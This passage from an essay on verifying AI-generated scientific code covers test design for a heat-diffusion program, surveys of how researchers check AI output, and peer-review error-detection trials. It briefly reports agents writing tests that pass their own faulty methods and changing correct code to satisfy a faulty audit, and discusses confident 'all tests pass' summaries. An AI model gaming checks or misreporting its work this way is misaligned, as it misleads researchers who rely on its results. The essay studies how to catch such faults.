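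The same limitation applies to data analysis. The Fred Hutch guide suggests reading the papers that describe a dataset to find facts the output must satisfy, such as the number of sequences or the maximum number of mutations in each, and stopping the program if the output doesn't satisfy them. In the eye study, the expected number of eyes would have been a good check. Confirming that the included and excluded eyes added up to the total would not have revealed the error, because the wrong inequality only moved 184 eyes from one group to the other.

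A limiting case simplifies the problem until the answer is obvious. If the whole rod starts at the same temperature, *u*₀, no heat spreads along it, and the temperature everywhere should be *u*₀e^(−*kt*). Checking this catches the missing loss term but not the doubled *D*, because *D* multiplies zero. A limiting case usually removes part of the equation and can't test that part, so a tester needs several that remove different parts.

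A known symmetry is easier to test, but the test often catches fewer faults. For example, a hot spot in the exact middle of the rod should spread equally to the left and right. Both faulty programs pass this test. It would catch an indexing error that shifts the temperatures one position to the left, but it misses any fault that affects both sides equally.

A more demanding test is to build a problem around a known solution. The tester chooses an answer first, such as *u* = e^(−*t*)cos(π*x*) on a rod of length 1. Substituting it into the equation leaves a remainder of

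(*D*π² + *k* − 1)*u*.

If the tester adds this remainder to the program as an artificial source of heat, the chosen answer becomes the exact solution, and the program should reproduce it. With *D* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, a program that doubles *D* would soon settle at about 48% of the correct values. A program that omits the loss term would be only about 1% too high, so it would pass a test with a 2% tolerance.

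Refining the calculation helps distinguish such a fault from ordinary numerical error. If the tester divides the rod into smaller pieces and takes shorter time steps, a correct program gets closer to the chosen answer, while the faulty one remains 1% too high. The tester could also choose a larger *k*, so that the loss term has more effect.

These tests work only if someone other than the agent works out the expected answer. If the agent derives the remainder from its own faulty equation, the program will pass, much as svb's incorrect methods passed the tests its agent wrote. Testers should also suspect the test when a program fails, because HelixForge's agents changed correct code to satisfy a faulty audit.

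The Fred Hutch guide recommends a slow but obviously correct version of the program, which would catch a doubled *D* if the agent introduced it while speeding up the code. The guide also suggests writing separate, very readable code for a small part of the data, checking it carefully and requiring the full pipeline to give the same result. This check could have exposed the strict inequality in the eye study, but only if the small sample included an eye exactly on the boundary.

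The table shows which faults in the rod program each test would detect. The last column covers the case where the person who designs the tests also believes that the rod loses no heat.

| Test | *D* doubled | Heat loss missing from the code | Heat loss missing from code and specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of heat | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Uniform starting temperature | Missed | Caught | Missed |
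| Left-right symmetry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Problem with a known solution | Caught | Caught if the tolerance is tight enough | Missed |
| Slow version | Caught if only the fast version is wrong | Caught if only the fast version is wrong | Missed |

Every test in the last column passes because its expected answer comes from the same incomplete equation. The conservation test, for example, would check that the total heat stays constant, which it would in the faulty program.

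Measurements of a real rod could reveal the problem, provided nobody had adjusted *D* to make the wrong equation fit. A reader who knows that hot metal cools in air could also spot it. The Fred Hutch guide has an agent translate code back into mathematical notation, which would let such a reader look for the missing term in one line instead of searching the source code. The reader would still need to compare that line with the code, because an agent that expects a heat-loss term might add one that the code lacks.

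## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A knowledgeable reader can spot a missing heat-loss term only by looking at the equation, and many researchers apparently don't look. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 of researchers' written accounts of using AI for programming. Fewer than one in five mentioned reading the code.

### What researchers say they check

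The accounts come from a survey in the summer of 2025, and nearly all the respondents were in the United States. Students were the largest group, and the median respondent had six years of programming experience. Each respondent described one recent task and explained how they had decided the AI's output was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the accounts. They sorted the checks described in them into twelve kinds, and an account could mention several.

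| Check | Accounts, of 506 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation, published work or a reference implementation | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with an earlier or known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
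| Used automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 10 | 2.0% |
| Worked out the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

Code can run successfully and still contain silent errors. Some of the 267 people in the first row probably did more than run the code, because O'Brien and colleagues also put vague answers such as "I tested it" in this category.

O'Brien and colleagues care less about how formal a check is than about whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between researcher and tool. Consulting a reference, comparing with a known result, asking another person and calculating by hand can all provide such evidence. These four checks appear in at most 99 accounts (20%), and in fewer if any account mentions more than one. Consulting a reference could also just mean looking up a function's documentation, which explains what the function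 does but doesn't show whether the program's result is right.

The checks depended on the task:

| Task | Accounts | Ran the code and reported no other check | Reported more than one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 31 (35%) | 33 (38%) |
| Data handling | 121 | 26 (21%) | About half |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 7 (13%) | 28 (51%) |
| Mathematical and scientific computing | 59 | 7 (12%) | 34 (58%) |

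People rarely relied on a successful run alone when the code implemented mathematics or statistics, which is reassuring. One respondent calculated a few electrical current balances by hand and compared them with the AI's output. Another tried the code on a small dataset with a known regression result. Data handling, the most common task, is more worrying. It includes filters like the one that left 184 eyes out of the clinical analysis without an error message.

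About a third of the respondents said they regularly use code review, and 29% said they regularly use unit tests. Yet when describing how they had checked the AI's output, only 2% mentioned another person's review and 3% mentioned automated tests. Perhaps the tasks were too small to justify either, or the review came later. But some researchers who have a review process may not be applying it to code from an AI tool.

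Respondents each recalled a single episode, and nobody inspected the code. They may have left out checks they considered too obvious, or claimed some they had skipped. O'Brien and colleagues recruited them partly through mailing lists for people interested in research programming, who may be more careful than most. The ranking of the checks is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. People probably underreported reading the code more than asking a colleague, because a colleague's review takes arranging and is easier to remember.

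### Reviewers' confidence in their own checking

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. Their confidence in evaluating the output averaged a little above 4.

Respondents' confidence ratings were almost unrelated to the checks they reported. The correlation between confidence and the number of different checks was only 0.05. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.14, but even that would account for only 2% of the variation in confidence. Which of the common checks a respondent had used didn't reliably predict confidence either.

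Confidence in the evaluation was more closely related to confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and to respondents' confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). These two ratings were unrelated to each other, so together they account for about a fifth of the variation. Trust in the tool may partly replace checking. The number of checks may also be a poor measure of care, because running the program once counts the same as a thorough comparison with a reference implementation. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. In either case, colleagues can infer little about how a reviewer checked the code from her saying she is sure it is right.

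Programmers with less than roughly four years of experience were more confident in the tool than in themselves, while more experienced programmers were more confident in themselves. Confidence in the tool was the same at every level of experience, so the difference came entirely from programmers' confidence in themselves. A student supervising an agent may therefore be the least inclined to overrule it. But selection could explain part of the pattern, because people who distrusted a tool for some task would not have used it and so would have had no episode to describe.

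Experienced programmers reported doing roughly the same checks as beginners but were somewhat more confident in their evaluations. They may have been overconfident, or they may have noticed more in the same output. For example, an experienced analyst glancing at a table may notice that a matrix should be symmetric and isn't.

People who doubt the AI's output don't necessarily check it more. Respondents were less confident in evaluating the output for debugging than for other tasks, yet they were especially likely to check it only by running the code. When an error message disappears, they may feel the fix has succeeded even if it has changed the scientific analysis.

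### Following up on a third of requests

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in OpenAI's ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, a record that doesn't depend on the scientists' memory. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Some of the messages came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese trade-press summary.

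The web page for OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* has the heading "Scientists stay involved even after delegating tasks to ChatGPT". This describes the finding fairly, but staying involved does not necessarily mean checking the work. A scientist can follow up without checking anything, for example by asking for larger axis labels, or can check the work without following up, for example by comparing the output with a reference implementation and finding that they agree.

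Most of the checks that O'Brien and colleagues list happen outside the conversation. Asking the tool to explain its code does produce another message, but only 14 accounts mentioned doing so. A researcher who runs the code usually writes back only if something goes wrong. Follow-ups therefore mostly record problems that researchers noticed or things they wanted, and a silent error that nobody notices doesn't lead to one. The other two-thirds of requests must include work that scientists checked and accepted, work they corrected themselves and work they never checked, but we can't tell from the messages how much there was of each.

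Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request required more expertise. They may have focused their attention on the work that needed it most. But the AI's answers to those requests may also have been worse or harder to understand, which would lead to more follow-ups even if scientists were equally careful with everything.

More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, so the rate for code could be quite different. Software classified the messages, and the researchers did not read them. This protected the scientists' privacy, but critics quoted by Nature pointed out that it also prevented the researchers from checking the labels by hand. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports that criticism and adds that the participants were already interested in using AI. All three researchers work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor,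 and the study had not been peer reviewed.

Checking the AI's answers takes time. In a survey of 251 of the scientists, about 45% said that having to check or correct the answers limited the AI's value. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another survey, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

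The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that research coding would take nearly three times as long without AI. At that rate, an hour of coding with AI saves almost two hours, and a quarter of that saving is just under 30 minutes. That is enough time to run a script and look through a table of results, and it may be enough to read a short script properly, but Ewels needed a month to validate RustQC.

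### How many planted errors reviewers find

Experimenters can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. Surveys can't measure this, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewed work contained. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers of scientific papers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

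In the largest trial described here, published in the Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues took three reports of randomised medical trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* states that 607 reviewers were invited. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on peer review, each altered report also contained five minor errors and was assessed by between 418 and 522 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. On average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29 to 33%.

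The reviewers also differed a lot from one another. If each had had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4 errors. It was 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average, which suggests that some reviewers were much more skilled or careful than others.

Adding a second and third reviewer helps, but not enough: three reviewers who each find 29% of the errors would together still miss about 36%, even if their misses were independent, which is unlikely. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a meta-analysis showing that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. Weak agreement is a problem for an editor who needs a decision, but it is a reason to have more than one reviewer if they also notice different errors.

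Reviewers seem to be even worse at noticing what is missing. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency is typically something the paper should have stated and didn't. The missing term in the tritium model is more like this than like an inserted error, because every line on the page could look correct. However, the experiments used different papers and methods, so the difference between a fifth and a third may not mean much.

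Lack of time doesn't obviously explain these results. In a trial of reviewer training at the BMJ, trained and untrained reviewers both spent just under two hours on a manuscript. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review from 2016, combines that trial with three others, for a total of 616 reviewers. Training, mentoring and feedback had no detectable effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied considerably between trials and the confidence interval was fairly wide, so a modest benefit is possible. The trials tested short workshops, study packages and advice from editors or senior reviewers, which involve much less training than the years it takes to learn a field.

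### How far peer review resembles code review

Refereeing a paper is like reviewing a program in that the reviewer judges finished work that may look convincing even when it is wrong. But a referee usually has only the text and can't rerun a medical trial, whereas someone reviewing a program can change an input and look at the result. A referee may also stop listing errors once she has found enough to recommend rejection, so the experiments may understate how many she could have found. Someone who has to make a program work must keep looking for errors after finding the first few.

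Other differences make code harder to review. Nine major errors in one paper are easier to find than one mistaken "greater than or equal to" in 20,000 lines of code. At the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier, two hours of careful reading would cover 600 lines, or 3% of such a program. The BMJ's reviewers also knew the kind of paper they were reading, while few people know both a scientific field and the programming language an agent has used.

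METR found that the project maintainers were also inconsistent when reviewing code, although its experiment didn't measure how many real errors they missed. The experiments on papers show that knowledgeable people who know they are reviewing can spend a couple of hours on a paper and still miss most of its errors, but they don't show that a scientist will find 30% of the errors in an agent's code.

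A respondent in O'Brien and colleagues' survey was refereeing a paper and could tell from the text that something was wrong, but had no hope of finding the cause in about 2,000 lines of code. The respondent described the problem to ChatGPT, which located the error at once. ChatGPT was better at searching the code, but it might not have found the error if the referee had not recognised that the result was wrong and told it what to look for.

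### Whether a confident report lowers scrutiny

A 2022 Stanford study on insecure code raised the question of whether AI assistants make programmers overconfident in what they write. A more specific worry with coding agents is that reviewers will look less carefully because of a message such as "all tests pass".

The available evidence on whether human reviewers catch the errors is indirect. It comes from a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, from which O'Brien and colleagues took their confidence questions. Respondents who were more confident in the AI reported less critical evaluation of its output, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more. Trust in the AI may have reduced scrutiny, but easy tasks would produce the same pattern, because people have good reason both to trust the AI with them and to check less.

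Experiments on other AI aids come closer to showing a cause. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations could make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right. An agent's closing message often explains what the agent changed and why the change should work. O'Brien and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check, as a long scientific program does.

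None of this isolates the effect of a confident tone. An experiment could isolate it by giving reviewers the same faulty code with a confident summary, a cautious summary or no summary, and counting the faults they found. The reviewers would need to know the science, because a programmer without that knowledge might miss a wrong equation in all three cases.

Fluent code may also discourage scrutiny, regardless of the message that accompanies it. In a study by Ken Gu and colleagues (2024), 22 professional analysts checked analyses written by an AI. They started by checking what the AI had done, then turned to whether the data made sense once something looked wrong. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a silent error may never look wrong enough to make them check the data.

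Changing what reviewers see, and when, can help them catch errors. In another experiment that O'Brien and colleagues cite, people who had to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to over-rely on it, though this took them more effort. A reviewer could similarly write down roughly what the output should look like before opening the agent's summary. Showing programmers where the model was uncertain is less promising. In one study, cues that marked likely errors drew programmers' attention to them, but highlighting tokens by their probability did not change what programmers did. A confidence score that ranks errors well could therefore still fail in practice if reviewers don't respond to it.

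### What a review requirement adds

Most of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents used chat tools. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of them, and only seven people named Claude Code. When a researcher copies code from a chat window and runs it, often nobody has run it before. A coding agent has usually run its program already and fixed whatever made it crash. So running the code, the check that people report most often, may now largely repeat what the agent has done.

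Suppose an AI writes 100 programs, of which ten crash and another 20 contain silent errors. If the programs come from a chat tool, a reviewer who runs each one once finds the ten that crash but misses the 20 with silent errors. If they come from an agent that has already repaired the ten that crash, the same reviewer finds nothing wrong and accepts all 100, including the 20 with silent errors.

A reviewer can still learn something by running the program herself, because her computer and data may differ from the agent's. Running the plugin with the real service exposed its fault, but the error in the NMR scripts was noticed only when someone compared results from different computers.

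Longer programs make a superficial review more likely, and agents can produce long programs in an afternoon. One respondent admitted to reading less of the code as it became longer and more complicated, and relying more on running it to see what happened. Another, who ran the code before reading it, said, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

A superficial review can do harm. If an aligner's documentation says that a person reviewed the code, a biologist may trust it more than she would on the agent's word alone, even though the reviewer only saw it run successfully once and looked at the agent's summary.

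Human review can work much better than this, as it did when adversarial review and extensive testing exposed the missing tritium term. Weak human review is one argument for letting agents do more of the checking, but if a reviewer only ran the program, we can't tell what an expert could have found by examining it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that programming tools should display whether the code ran, whether anyone compared its output with known values, and whether anyone consulted an independent reference. A project could also ask its reviewers to state which of these checks they did. "Ran without errors on my laptop" and "matched the old program on 10,000 reads, apart from ties" would both count as human review, but only the second would give the biologist a reason to trust the aligner.
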